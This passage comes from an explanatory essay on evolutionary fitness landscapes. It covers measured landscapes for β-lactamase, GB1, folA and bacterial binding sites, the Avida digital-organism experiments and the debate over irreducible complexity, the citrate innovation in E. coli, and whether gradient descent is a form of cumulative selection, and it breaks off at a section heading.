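Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, studied five mutations in the gene for a β-lactamase, an enzyme with which bacteria destroy penicillin and similar antibiotics. They built all 32 combinations in *E. coli* and measured the lowest dose of the antibiotic cefotaxime that stopped each strain growing. This dose was 0.088 micrograms per millilitre for the original gene and about 4,100 for the gene with all five mutations.

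Five mutations can occur in 120 orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), but only 18 of these are accessible, meaning that every step raises resistance. One of the mutations, M182T, shows why so many orders fail. By itself, it doesn't raise resistance and may slightly lower it. But if the gene already has another of the five, G238S, adding M182T raises resistance from 1.4 to 32. G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down the drug but also less stable. M182T restores that stability, so it doesn't help an enzyme that is already stable.

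No population on this landscape can get stuck in the way Wright worried about, even though 102 of the 120 orders are blocked. Every combination except the full set has a neighbour with higher resistance, so there is only one peak. A population takes whichever improvement turns up rather than following an order set in advance, so the blocked orders don't trap it. Along one of the likeliest routes, resistance rises from 0.088 to 1.4, 360, 2,100, 2,900 and finally 4,100.

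The blocked orders make evolution more predictable. Weinreich and colleagues estimate that half of all populations would follow one of four orders, or one of two if mutations with larger benefits are more likely to spread. However, they picked these five mutations because the combination was known to work well, and they left out every other mutation the gene could acquire. A less favourable set of mutations might have produced several peaks.

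### Detours in a protein

Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, allowed more alternatives at each site. They made all 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations of amino acids at four sites of GB1, a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. They chose sites that interact strongly. They measured fitness as how well the protein folds and binds in a test tube, which may not match how well a bacterium with that protein would grow.

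They first considered only two amino acids per site, as in the β-lactamase study. In 29 cases, the version with all four mutations was the only peak. Between one and 12 of the 24 possible orders of mutation were accessible in these cases.

They then allowed all 20 amino acids and looked at about 20,000 examples of reciprocal sign epistasis, where two mutations are each harmful alone but beneficial together. In more than 40% of them, the protein could get around the valley by a *conversion*, in which one of the two sites changes to a third amino acid, the other site mutates, and the first site then changes to its final amino acid. In fewer than 20%, it could get around the valley by the kind of detour through another site described earlier.

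Detours could be more common in the whole protein, because more sites could provide them. With four sites, each blocked pair had 38 possible detours, of which 0.27 worked on average, or about 0.7%. GB1 has 56 amino acids, so each blocked pair in the whole protein has 19 × 54 = 1,026 possible detours, and at the same rate about seven would work. This is probably an overestimate, because a detour requires a third site that changes the effects of the other two, and Wu and colleagues had selected sites that are unusually likely to do so.

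Wu and colleagues used a statistical model to fill in the genotypes missing from their data. In the completed landscape, 15 peaks were fitter than the wild type, and greedy walks reached one of them from 99% of all genotypes. These walks could swap any amino acid for any other in one step. A single DNA mutation can produce at most nine of the 19 alternatives, so real populations have fewer paths around a fitness valley.

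### A gene segment with 514 peaks

The experiment now cited most often against Wright's worry avoids this problem by changing DNA letters directly. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues edited nine neighbouring letters of the *E. coli* gene *folA*. The gene codes for dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that bacteria need and the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. These nine letters encode three amino acids and have 4⁹ = 262,144 possible versions. The team measured the fitness of 99.7% of them in six parallel cultures, with enough trimethoprim to halve the bacteria's growth.

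About 93% of the versions produced an enzyme that didn't work. Papkou and colleagues kept the 18,000 or so that did, plus the nonfunctional versions next to them, which gave a connected landscape of 135,178 genotypes. Of its 514 peaks, 408 are less fit than the wild type, but 74 are high peaks, with at least a hundred times its resistance to trimethoprim.

They then simulated a million adaptive walks from random starting points. Only 14% of the peaks are high, but 76.5% of the walks ended on one of them, after 5.6 steps on average. When they simulated whole populations, in which several mutations can compete at once, 73% of the populations reached a high peak.

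The walks succeed mainly because of one position in the enzyme. Every high peak has either aspartate or glutamate there, two amino acids with similar chemistry and similar DNA codes. Few versions without either of them work, so acquiring one usually brings a large gain in fitness, and 78% of the walks that reached a high peak began with that change. The walks also succeed because a typical genotype has around 1,200 shortest uphill paths to high peaks and only about two to low ones.

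Unlike in GB1, detours made little difference. The shortest uphill path to a high peak took 6.65 mutations on average, compared with 6.06 if no step had been blocked. Chance mostly affected which high peak a population reached. A thousand walks from the same starting point ended on an average of about 30 different high peaks.

### Whether 76% is a surprising result

Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, asked whether other landscapes are as easy to climb. They reproduced the *folA* result and ran the same kind of walks on five more landscapes, including GB1. To judge how rugged each landscape is, they shuffled its fitness values at random among the genotypes and counted the peaks again.

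| Landscape | Genotypes measured | Peaks | Peaks after shuffling | Peaks as share of shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus spike protein | 32,739 | 135 | 2,042 | 7% |
| *folA*, connected part | 135,178 | 514 | 5,913 | 9% |
| GB1 | 149,362 | 182 | 2,012 | 9% |
| Sea anemone fluorescent protein | 8,192 | 75 | 589 | 13% |
| *E. coli* sequence that controls protein production | 197,890 | 2,388 | 8,932 | 27% |
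| Yeast transfer RNA | 4,176 | 85 | 313 | 27% |
| *folA*, all genotypes | 261,382 | 4,055 | 9,342 | 43% |

The share of walks that reached the highest 14% of peaks ranged from 32% for the fluorescent protein to 97%. The share expected by chance is higher than 14%, because more walks tend to end on higher peaks even on a completely random landscape. In Li and Zhang's simulations of random landscapes with four letters per site, about 25% of walks reached the top 14% of peaks, whatever the number of sites. A share of 76% is therefore well above chance, but the fluorescent protein's 32% is only slightly above it.

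Li and Zhang then compared each real landscape with a simple model called *Rough Mount Fuji*. Fitness in the model falls by one unit for each site that differs from a chosen best genotype, and every genotype also gets a random bonus or penalty. Making the random part larger creates more peaks. When they matched the model to a real landscape in size and number of peaks, walks on the model generally did as well as walks on the real landscape, or better. They conclude that the *folA* result is what we should expect from a landscape of that size and ruggedness.

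Part of the original surprise arose because the *folA* landscape is less rugged than it first seemed. Papkou and colleagues had said that a maximally rugged landscape would have a similar number of peaks. Each genotype has 27 neighbours, so on a random landscape it is a peak with probability 1/28, and 18,029 working genotypes divided by 28 is 644, not far from the real landscape's 514. But a working genotype is always fitter than its nonfunctional neighbours, so to be a peak it only has to exceed its working ones. When Li and Zhang shuffled fitness among only the working genotypes, they counted about 1,487 peaks, nearly three times as many as the real landscape has.

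The 76% figure still stands after this criticism, but it is evidence for something different. The Rough Mount Fuji model rewards partial progress, because fitness rises on average as a genotype gets closer to the best one. If real landscapes behave like the model, they have a general slope that selection can follow, as Häggström and Felsenstein had argued they should. They don't seem to have another property that makes evolution easier than their ruggedness would suggest.

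### Peaks among genes that don't work

The full *folA* landscape appears much more rugged than its connected part, with 4,055 peaks rather than 514. If the fitness values were independent, we would expect about 9,360 (262,144/28). Most of the 4,055 are probably not real peaks, however. Any peak of the full landscape that lies in the connected part must also be a peak there, because restricting the landscape adds no neighbours. At least 3,541 of the peaks must therefore be among the 126,204 genotypes that Papkou and colleagues left out.

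All but ten of those genotypes are nonfunctional, and bacteria with nonfunctional versions grew about as badly as bacteria whose gene had two stop signals in the middle. If these versions differ only by measurement error, one in 28 will look like a peak by chance, or about 4,500 in total. Error could account for all of the extra peaks.

This also affects Li and Zhang's figure for the full landscape, where 69% of walks reached the highest 14% of peaks. That 14% is 567 of the 4,055 peaks, more than the connected part has in total, so some of them must be versions that don't work. The 76% for the connected part is a better measure of how often selection finds a good enzyme.

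### One mutation that changes the rest of the landscape

Two landscapes can have the same number of peaks and still differ in how easy they are to climb. Schulz, Tan and colleagues (*Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability*, 2025) measured 1,024 versions of an antibody against the coronavirus, which varied at ten sites with two possible states each. They displayed the versions on the surface of yeast cells and used the amount of each one there as a sign of how stably it folds.

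A mutation at one site, number 53, changes the effects of mutations at nearly all the others. Schulz and colleagues fixed this site in each state and simulated adaptive walks over the other nine. Walks could reach the fittest version from very few starting points with the original amino acid, but from nearly every starting point with the mutation. With the mutation, walks from around half of the starting points reached it more often than not, even though the mutation also increased the number of peaks.

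The mutation brings a large gain, so selection usually picks it first. It then leaves fewer routes open, but they tend to lead to the fittest version. For comparison, the team generated 50 landscapes from the NK model with as many peaks as the antibody landscape and the same distance from the start to the fittest version. No simulated population succeeded on about half of them, and very few landscapes came close to the antibody's success rate.

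This seems to contradict Li and Zhang's finding that models of equal ruggedness do at least as well as real landscapes. One likely reason is that the two teams used different models. In Rough Mount Fuji, average fitness rises steadily towards the best genotype from any distance. In the NK landscapes, each site had two partners (K = 2), so a site is sure to contribute what it does in the best genotype only if it and both its partners match that genotype. When five of the ten sites differ, that holds for only about 8% of sites on average, so most of the slope lies close to the best genotype, whereas the antibody's climb starts eight mutations away. Both results would make sense if real landscapes slope towards their best genotypes from further away than these NK landscapes do.

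The choice of mutations probably also helped. Schulz and colleagues used the mutations that appear most often in the antibodies of recovered patients, so selection in those patients had already favoured them. A random set of mutations might well be harder to combine.

### Landscapes where most walks get stuck

The least climbable landscapes measured so far come from gene regulation. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026), in *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, studied CRP, Fis and IHF, proteins that switch many genes on or off by attaching to short stretches of DNA called binding sites. They varied eight letters of a binding site placed in front of a gene for green fluorescent protein. Stronger binding makes the cell glow less, so they could sort cells by brightness and sequence each group.

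| Regulator | Genotypes measured | Peaks | Peaks after shuffling | Peaks above the wild type | Walks ending on those peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 31,975 | 2,154 | 2,308 | 61 | 10% |
| Fis | 43,222 | 2,312 | 2,405 | 172 | 15% |
| IHF | 41,325 | 2,453 | 2,373 | 199 | 13% |

These landscapes have nearly the same number of peaks as random ones, and between 85% and 90% of walks ended on a site weaker than the natural one. But walks reached the high peaks almost three times as often as after shuffling, so some of the order that helps selection must remain. Random drift also helped, and between 18% and 21% of simulated populations of only 100 reached a high peak.

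Westmann and colleagues note that binding sites in animals, plants and fungi have much smoother landscapes. They suggest that bacterial landscapes are more rugged because the sites are symmetrical and about twice as long, which gives their letters more chances to interact. But some of the ruggedness may come from the experiment, because random errors make any landscape look more like a shuffled one. When the team remeasured a sample of the binding sites by a more direct method, the two sets of results correlated at 0.73 to 0.81, so one or both methods have considerable error.

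Their data also lack between a third and a half of the genotypes, depending on the regulator. If a genotype's only fitter neighbour is missing, the genotype will look like a peak. Shuffling keeps the same gaps, so the comparison with shuffled landscapes is still fair, but the true share of walks that get stuck could be lower. When the team repeated the walks with an allowance for measurement error, the number of peaks changed, but the walks still visited much the same genotypes.

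### Errors, doses and starting points

Measurement error is a problem for all these studies, because a single wrong comparison between neighbours can create a false peak. Suppose a genotype has one fitter neighbour, with a 2% advantage, and each measurement is typically off by 5%. About 39% of the time, the genotype will look fitter than that neighbour and be mistaken for a peak. In the *folA* experiment, the culture began with five million cells, about 19 per version, and Papkou and colleagues could not reliably detect differences below 5%. About 11% of neighbouring genotypes differ by less than that. Treating these differences as neutral made the walks longer, but high peaks remained easy to reach.

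Schulz and colleagues tried to remove the error by discarding all interactions among more than three sites. Their two repeat experiments then agreed almost perfectly. But if any of the discarded interactions were real, the filtered landscape is smoother than the true one.

Each experiment also measures fitness in one environment. Das, Direito and colleagues (2020), in *Predictable properties of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs*, modelled mutations that make bacteria more resistant to an antibiotic but slow their growth when it is absent. Here are the growth rates from their example with two such mutations. The wild type is written 00, and a dose of 1 halves its growth rate.

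| Dose | 00 | 10 | 01 | 11 | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 00 |
| 1.3 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 10 and 01 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 11 |

The landscape has one peak without the drug or at a high dose and two at doses in between, even though each mutation's effects on resistance and drug-free growth don't depend on which other mutations are present. Das and colleagues found the same pattern with more mutations, but populations that started from the wild type could still reach every peak. The number of peaks at one dose is therefore a poor guide to the landscape at another, and a patient's body exposes bacteria to many doses. However, Papkou and colleagues report that their landscape doesn't fit this kind of trade-off.

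Starting points matter even more. Most of the *folA* walks began at a random genotype in the connected part, and 87% of these genotypes have a nonfunctional enzyme. Natural *E. coli* starts with a working enzyme, which already has aspartate at the crucial position. The 76% success rate therefore largely measures how often selection can repair a broken gene. Papkou and colleagues examined some starting points separately, and from 21% of these, none of a thousand walks reached a high peak. Walks from the rest must therefore succeed about 97% of the time. A population that began with the natural gene would probably do better than average. Random starting points are more realistic for the regulators, because a new binding site has to evolve from whatever DNA is next to a gene.

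### Small pieces of a large landscape

A genotype that is a peak in one of these experiments may not be a peak in the whole genome. The *folA* experiment compared each genotype with 27 neighbours, whereas the *E. coli* genome has over four million letters and about 14 million possible single mutations. For a bacterium on one of the 408 low peaks, none of the 27 tested changes is an improvement, but many mutations elsewhere in the genome may be. Those improvements won't necessarily open a route to a better version of this enzyme.

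As with the short RNA molecules described earlier, high peaks in the connected part of the *folA* landscape are common enough to hide the difference between cumulative and single-step selection. About one in 1,800 of its genotypes is a high peak, so 5,000 random draws would have a 94% chance of including at least one.

The β-lactamase shows that gap more clearly if we ask how long a population that starts with the original gene would wait for the five mutations. Papkou and colleagues put the mutation rate of *E. coli* at 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per letter per generation, and only one of the three possible changes to a letter gives the required mutation. All five mutations would therefore arise together in about one birth in 5 × 10⁵⁰. By the figures given earlier for bacteria, there have been fewer than 10⁴⁴ births since life began. A population that keeps each improvement waits for only one mutation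 at a time, and in a culture of a billion cells, any particular mutation arises about once every 14 generations.

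## Digital organisms evolved with and without reward for intermediate steps

The measured landscapes described so far cover only a few sites, so they can show whether selection improves an enzyme but not how a function that needs dozens of parts first arises. Biologists and computer scientists have studied this with *digital organisms*, computer programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for computing time. Researchers can record every mutation in these organisms' history and rerun it with one thing changed. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used digital organisms to ask whether selection can build a complex function, and whether it still can when the simpler functions along the way are not rewarded.

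### How Avida works

The digital organisms run in a software program called Avida. Each organism's genome is a ring of instructions from a set of 26, which a simulated processor carries out in order. Some of these instructions copy the genome, one instruction at a time, and split off the copy as an offspring. The offspring takes a place near its parent on a grid that holds up to 3,600 organisms, and any organism already there dies. Copying errors can change, insert or delete an instruction. About one in five copies of a 50-instruction genome has at least one error.

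An organism's fitness is how fast it reproduces. It can reproduce faster by copying itself more efficiently or by getting extra computing time, which it receives for performing logic functions on 32-digit strings of zeros and ones. Each function works on one or two strings, position by position.

| Function | Output is 1 where | Fewest nand operations | Computing time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
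| NOT | the input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | one chosen input is 1 or the other is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | one chosen input is 1 and the other is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | the inputs differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | the inputs are the same | 5 | 32 |

Only one of the 26 instructions, *nand*, performs logic, so an organism has to build every other function by combining nands with instructions that read, move and output the strings. The reward doubles with each extra nand a function needs. An organism earns each reward only once, but the rewards multiply. An organism that performs all nine functions therefore gets 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times the basic rate.

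An organism gets no reward for EQU if even one of the 32 digits in its output is wrong. It gets partial credit only for completing simpler functions, whereas in the weasel program any resemblance to the target improves the score. Avida checks an organism's output rather than comparing its genome with a stored one, and many different genomes can perform EQU.

The simpler functions are nevertheless closely related to EQU. This is the shortest way to compute it, using the inputs 1100 and 1010:

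1. Nand the two inputs, which gives 0111. This is NAND.
2. Nand the first input with that result, which gives 1011. This is OR_N.
3. Nand the second input with the result of step 1, which gives 1101. This is OR_N with the inputs swapped.
4. Nand the results of steps 2 and 3, which gives 0110. This is XOR.
5. Nand that result with itself, which gives 1001. This is EQU.

Every intermediate result here is a function that Avida rewards.

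### Taking the rewards away

Lenski and colleagues started each population with 3,600 copies of a hand-written ancestor with 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the genome and 35 did nothing. No single mutation could give the ancestor even the simplest logic function. They then let each population evolve for about 16,000 generations, rewarding different functions.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
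|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The 360 populations consist of ten for each of the 36 ways to leave out the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions. EQU evolved at least once in each environment, including the one that gave no reward for NOR or XOR, the two most complex functions below EQU. The drop from 46% to 34% could be due to chance.

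When only EQU earned a reward, none of the 50 populations evolved it. They each tested about 21 million genotypes on average, compared with 12 million when all nine functions earned rewards, so they didn't fail because they tested too few. The result doesn't prove that EQU couldn't evolve under these conditions, since if each population had a 6% chance, all 50 would still fail about one time in 20. But the difference from the 46% success rate with all nine rewards is far too large to be due to chance.

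The organisms in the failed populations still inherited their parents' instructions, and selection still favoured faster copying, so their genomes were not drawn at random. But they received no credit for progress towards EQU. Their genomes also tended to be smaller, whereas genomes in the successful populations usually grew before EQU appeared. Besides having no simpler functions to build on, the failed populations may therefore have failed partly because they had fewer spare instructions in which a logic function could arise.

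### The history of one lineage

Lenski and colleagues traced one of the 23 successful populations from its most common final genotype back to the ancestor, counting a step whenever an offspring on this line differed from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Thirteen of the beneficial steps produced a new logic function, and six of these replaced a simpler function with a more complex one.

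Most of the 18 harmful mutations reduced fitness by less than 3%, and they may have spread only because a beneficial mutation soon followed in the same genome. The one at step 110, however, destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had this genotype, but one of them produced the offspring that first performed EQU. The mutation that enabled EQU also destroyed the ability to perform AND. The lineage therefore lost twofold and fourfold rewards and gained a 32-fold one, which left it with four times as much computing time as before step 110.

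Lenski and colleagues tested whether the harmful mutation had contributed to EQU by reversing it in the first organism that performed EQU. The organism could no longer perform EQU, so the lineage had crossed a fitness valley. In five of the 23 successful populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful, and in three of these, EQU depended on that mutation.

They also replaced each instruction in that organism's genome, one at a time, with a blank. EQU stopped working in 35 of the 60 cases. Eight of these 35 instructions came from the ancestor. The other 27 arose by mutation, 26 of them before any organism in the lineage performed EQU. Selection could not have kept those 26 mutations for the sake of EQU, which did not yet exist, but it could keep many of them for other uses, since 22 of the 35 instructions were also necessary for simpler functions.

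### Blocking harmful mutations

A harmful mutation proved essential in three populations, but these cases could have been lucky accidents that made no difference in the long run. Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* by removing harmful mutations from Avida. Covert's (2010) dissertation, *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, describes the method in an earlier version of the work. Before an offspring joined the population, the software ran its genome separately to measure its fitness. If a new mutation had lowered fitness, the software undid it and tried another.

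Under this rule, a population's fitness can only rise or stay the same. After about 45,000 generations, the 50 populations without harmful mutations had significantly lower fitness than 50 ordinary ones. Covert got the same result when he undid the harmful mutations without replacing them, and when he also blocked lethal ones. In each version, at least one population did as well as the best ordinary population, so it was possible to reach that fitness without harmful mutations, but most populations didn't.

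The lineages of the 50 ordinary populations contained 22,263 mutations, of which 1,746 were harmful when they arose. Covert found 36 that had reduced fitness by more than 1%, had since become beneficial because of a later mutation, and were still present at the end. For each, he started 20 populations from the organism with the harmful mutation and 20 from its parent, and blocked any new harmful mutations in both groups. The populations that started with the harmful mutation reached significantly higher fitness in 11 of the 36 comparisons, and the parent's populations did so in none.

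In the clearest example, a mutation made copying less efficient and reduced fitness by 9%. All 20 populations that started with it evolved EQU, and none of the 20 that started without it did. When Covert allowed harmful mutations again, 13 of 20 populations that started from the parent evolved EQU, each by way of a harmful mutation.

In a blog post about the 2013 paper, Covert describes the 11 mutations as necessary for continued evolution. That slightly overstates the result, because these comparisons lasted only about 3,600 generations, and the populations might have evolved by another route given more time. For the other 25 mutations, starting the population with the harmful mutation made no significant difference. Harmful steps therefore seldom mattered, but when they did, they could determine whether a population evolved the most complex function.

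In *From Bad to Good*, Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006) saw a similar effect in simulated RNA molecules. Mutations that were harmful at first accumulated almost as fast as beneficial ones without slowing the population's progress, partly because many became beneficial as they spread.

Covert and colleagues found that a much higher or much lower mutation rate reduced or removed the benefit. Sexual recombination did not, although it tends to separate pairs of mutations that are useful only together. The benefit probably persisted because the rewards in Avida are so large. If a pair of mutations multiplies fitness by eight, as in Covert's clearest example, it can spread even if half the offspring fail to inherit both.

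### Irreducible complexity

The biochemist Michael Behe argued in *Darwin's Black Box* (1996) that natural selection cannot plausibly build certain biological systems. He calls a system *irreducibly complex* if it consists of several interacting parts and stops working when any one of them is removed. His standard example is a mousetrap, which catches no mice at all without its spring. Because an incomplete version of such a system can't do the system's job, there seems to be nothing for selection to keep until every part is in place.

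*Once again, desperately dissing Avida*, a post on the pro-evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, points out that EQU fits this definition. Removing any one of 35 instructions from the first organism that performed EQU destroyed the function, yet EQU evolved by mutation and selection. Behe overlooks the possibility that the parts did other jobs earlier. An instruction that originally helped with a simpler function can become indispensable to EQU once later instructions depend on it.

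Winston Ewert, an intelligent design advocate who studied under Marks, replied that Avida's parts are too simple to count, because each is one of only 26 instructions, while the parts of a molecular machine are whole proteins. He calculated that a system of three Avida parts could easily turn up by chance among the roughly 50 million organisms in a run. He is right about three parts, but the odds of getting 35 particular instructions in particular places by chance are about 1 in 3 × 10⁴⁹. That figure understates the chance of evolving EQU, because many other sets would also work. The 50 populations rewarded only for EQU are better evidence, since none of them produced it by chance.

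Ewert's comparison of instructions with proteins is a stronger argument. A single copying error can supply any instruction an organism needs, whereas a new protein may need many mutations. The experiment shows that an irreducibly complex system can evolve when its parts arise easily, but not how selection would produce parts that are hard to make.

### Whether the experimenters built the staircase

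Ewert, Dembski and Marks raised a broader objection in a 2009 conference paper. Dembski (2009) argues in *Deconstructing Avida* that the experimenters helped the search by rewarding simple functions that lead to more complex ones. The paper calls this help "stair step active information", after Dembski and Marks's measure of how much a search improves on blind sampling. The experimenters chose a function with useful intermediates and rewarded those intermediates, and EQU never appeared without the rewards. Ewert later added that the important question is whether real biological systems have such intermediates, and that Avida "has simply assumed an answer to that question".

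Much of this is correct. The experimenters did design a series of rewarded steps, and the shortest calculation of EQU uses only rewarded functions. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck", and answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates. This is a good defence of the experiment as a test of the theory, because if EQU had evolved just as often without the intermediate rewards, the theory would have been wrong about why complex functions evolve.

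Ewert, Dembski and Marks also report that a simpler evolutionary search finds EQU using far fewer instructions. This shows that Avida is an inefficient way to find EQU, but Lenski and colleagues were studying how selection works in organisms that have to copy themselves, not looking for the fastest method.

The rewarded path to EQU was also much less specific than the objection suggests. The 23 parents of the first organisms to perform EQU could each already perform between four and eight of the simpler functions, but every function was missing from at least one parent. EQU appeared after 51 to 721 steps and depended on between 17 and 43 instructions. The populations therefore needed some rewarded intermediates but no particular one. How many they needed is unknown, because Lenski and colleagues removed the rewards for one, two or all eight of the simpler functions, but not for three to seven.

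The size of the rewards is a separate problem. Nelson and Sanford (2011), in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, note that a new function in Avida at least doubles fitness and can multiply it by 32, and that gains this large almost never happen in nature. When they reduced the benefits to about 7.5% or less, no new logic functions evolved.

Part of the reason is probably that Avida copies genomes so inaccurately. At the error rate Lenski and colleagues used, a function that depends on 28 instructions, the median for EQU, would break in about 7% of copies even without insertions and deletions, so selection couldn't maintain it for a reward smaller than about 7%. At the mutation rate given earlier for *E. coli*, a gene of 1,000 letters is miscopied only about once in 4.5 million copies, so bacteria can keep much smaller gains. Even so, we can't infer from Avida's success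 rates how fast complex functions evolve in living things.

### A new food source for *E. coli*

Lenski's laboratory also has evidence from living cells. Its long-term evolution experiment has kept twelve populations of *E. coli* growing for more than 60,000 generations on a small daily supply of glucose. In a typical population, fitness rose by about 70% over the first 50,000 generations, according to *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017). The growth medium also contains citrate, left over from a 1950 recipe designed for another purpose. It has about twelve molecules of citrate for every one of glucose, based on the amounts in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018). *E. coli* normally can't grow on citrate when oxygen is present, because it doesn't switch on the gene for the transporter that brings citrate into the cell.

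After about 31,000 generations, or 15 years, one of the twelve populations began to use citrate. A rearrangement of its DNA had allowed the transporter gene to work when oxygen was present. These bacteria grew only weakly on citrate, but by 33,000 generations their descendants used it much better, and the population had grown several times larger. To find out whether earlier mutations had made citrate use possible, researchers restarted evolution from frozen samples of the same population. Samples from later generations were more likely to evolve it again.

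*Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (2023) describes a likely explanation. Early in the experiment, some bacteria had adapted to eat acetate, a waste product that other cells released. This seems to have changed their metabolism so that taking in citrate became slightly beneficial rather than harmful. If so, this is sign epistasis, and it matches what happened in Avida. Selection favoured the earlier mutations because they helped the bacteria use acetate, and their effect on citrate use was incidental.

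In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) dispute that earlier mutations were necessary. They report that when they gave *E. coli* only citrate to eat, bacteria that could use it appeared within 12 to 100 generations. The change also worked when they moved it into a strain that had never evolved on citrate. They attribute the long delay in Lenski's experiment to two causes. The daily transfer to fresh medium left little time for citrate users to gain an advantage, and Lenski's strain, *E. coli* B, has a defect that stops it from recovering the succinate that the transporter pushes out in exchange for citrate. Because of this defect, it needed a second mutation to make full use of citrate, while K12, the strain they used, did not.

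Minnich and Hovde's results show that earlier mutations aren't always necessary for citrate use, but not that they made no difference in Lenski's population, which belonged to a different strain and lived on glucose. Even on their account, Lenski's bacteria changed in stages, with a first mutation that gave weak growth on citrate and a second that made it strong. The dispute is about whether still earlier mutations, kept for other reasons, had to come first. By making citrate the only food, Minnich and Hovde also made the first step far more rewarding, so it isn't surprising that it came sooner.

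Citrate use is a much smaller innovation than EQU, because *E. coli* already had a working transporter and only had to switch it on under new conditions. It is also a single case, seen in one of twelve populations. We can't learn from this experiment how many complex biological systems had useful intermediates, or from Avida, where the researchers decided which functions to reward. To find out for a particular system, biologists have to work out what its parts could have done before it was complete, as Nilsson and Pelger did for the eye.

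## Whether gradient descent is a form of cumulative selection

The programs in Avida and the bacteria in Lenski's flasks changed through random copying errors, most of them useless. Gradient descent calculates its changes instead of trying them out. Whether this counts as cumulative selection depends on whether random variation is essential to the idea or is just how living things produce improvements that selection can keep.

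### Arthur's three conditions

Arthur thinks gradient descent counts as cumulative selection because it meets the conditions he proposed in place of Lewontin's. The parameters vary at random, since in practice each step uses a random sample of the training examples, and another sample would give a slightly different step. Some states last longer than others, because the gradient is large when the network is far from its best and small when it is close. The network also has memory, because the step size η is small enough that each state resembles the last.

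The first condition can easily be removed without changing much. If every step uses all the training examples, nothing is random after the start, yet the network still builds on its earlier progress. The problem with the second condition is that a network also stays where it is when the loss around it is flat, however high. On the plain of the silent lock the gradient is zero, so a network there would never move, and by Arthur's measure it would be perfectly adapted.

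Arthur considers the objection that the gradient biases the variation and answers that selective breeding is biased too. But a breeder waits for random differences to appear and then chooses among them. Gradient descent is more like a breeder who knows how every gene affects milk yield and edits each one slightly to increase it, without choosing among the results.

In *What are Neural Networks made of?*, Schaub (2019) suggests that a network's random starting parameters supply the variation and the gradient selects from it. A large network starts with millions of random features, meaning parts that respond to some pattern in the input, and a few happen to be slightly useful. Schaub's hypothesis is that gradient steps strengthen those few, which then combine at random into new candidate features in higher layers. Schaub reports no experiment that tests this.

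Gradient descent differs from selection in that it keeps every step without checking whether the loss fell. With the loss (w − 3)² from the introduction, a step from w = 0 with η = 1.1 overshoots to 6.6 and raises the loss from 9 to about 13. Selection would reject this step, but gradient descent keeps it. Gradient descent therefore keeps its gains only if its steps are small enough to lower the loss as calculated. This difference matters more than two common objections to calling gradient descent selection, which are that it has no population and that it changes every parameter at once. Arthur's lottery model has no population either, only a single ticket, and a search by random mutation can also change every parameter at once.

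### How small mutations add up to a gradient step

Calculating a direction and trying random changes are more closely related than they look. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a search that uses no gradients and only one network:

1. Add a small random number to every parameter, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
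2. Measure the loss again. Keep the new parameters if the loss hasn't risen, and otherwise go back to the old ones.
3. Repeat.

If the mutation is small enough, the loss around the network is practically a flat slope, so only the part of the mutation that points up or down the slope affects the loss. For every mutation that goes uphill by some amount, an equally likely one goes downhill by the same amount, and the rule keeps only the second. Half of all trials therefore change nothing. In the other half, the network moves downhill by about 0.8σ on average. It also moves sideways, but the opposite sideways movement is just as likely, so over many trials these movements average to zero. What remains is an average movement of 0.4σ per trial, straight down the gradient:

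average change in θ = −(σ/√(2π)) × ∇L/|∇L|.

Here |∇L| is the steepness of the slope. Dividing by it leaves only the direction, so every step in this version of gradient descent has the same length.

A more lenient rule gives ordinary gradient descent. Suppose the search also keeps some harmful mutations, with probability e^(−βΔL), where ΔL is the rise in the loss and β sets how strict the rule is. For small mutations this is about 1 − βΔL. If the search kept everything, the average movement would be zero, so the net movement comes entirely from the uphill mutations it rejects. It rejects more of them where the slope is steeper, and the average change works out as

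−(βσ²/2) ∇L,

which is a gradient descent step with η = βσ²/2.

Whitelam and colleagues checked this on a network with 90 parameters that had to reproduce a sine wave. They ran the strict search 1,000 times from the same start and averaged each parameter over the runs. The averages closely followed the values that gradient descent produced. A deeper network with 7,489 parameters gave the same result. The match is exact only for vanishingly small mutations. With larger mutations, the network can still learn, but its parameters change differently than they do under gradient descent. Very large mutations hardly ever improve the network.

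On average, the two methods move in the same direction, but most of the mutation search's movement in any one trial is random. In the strict search on the larger network, a typical parameter moves about 0.005σ per trial in the useful direction and about 0.7σ at random, which is about 150 times as far.

### What a random direction costs

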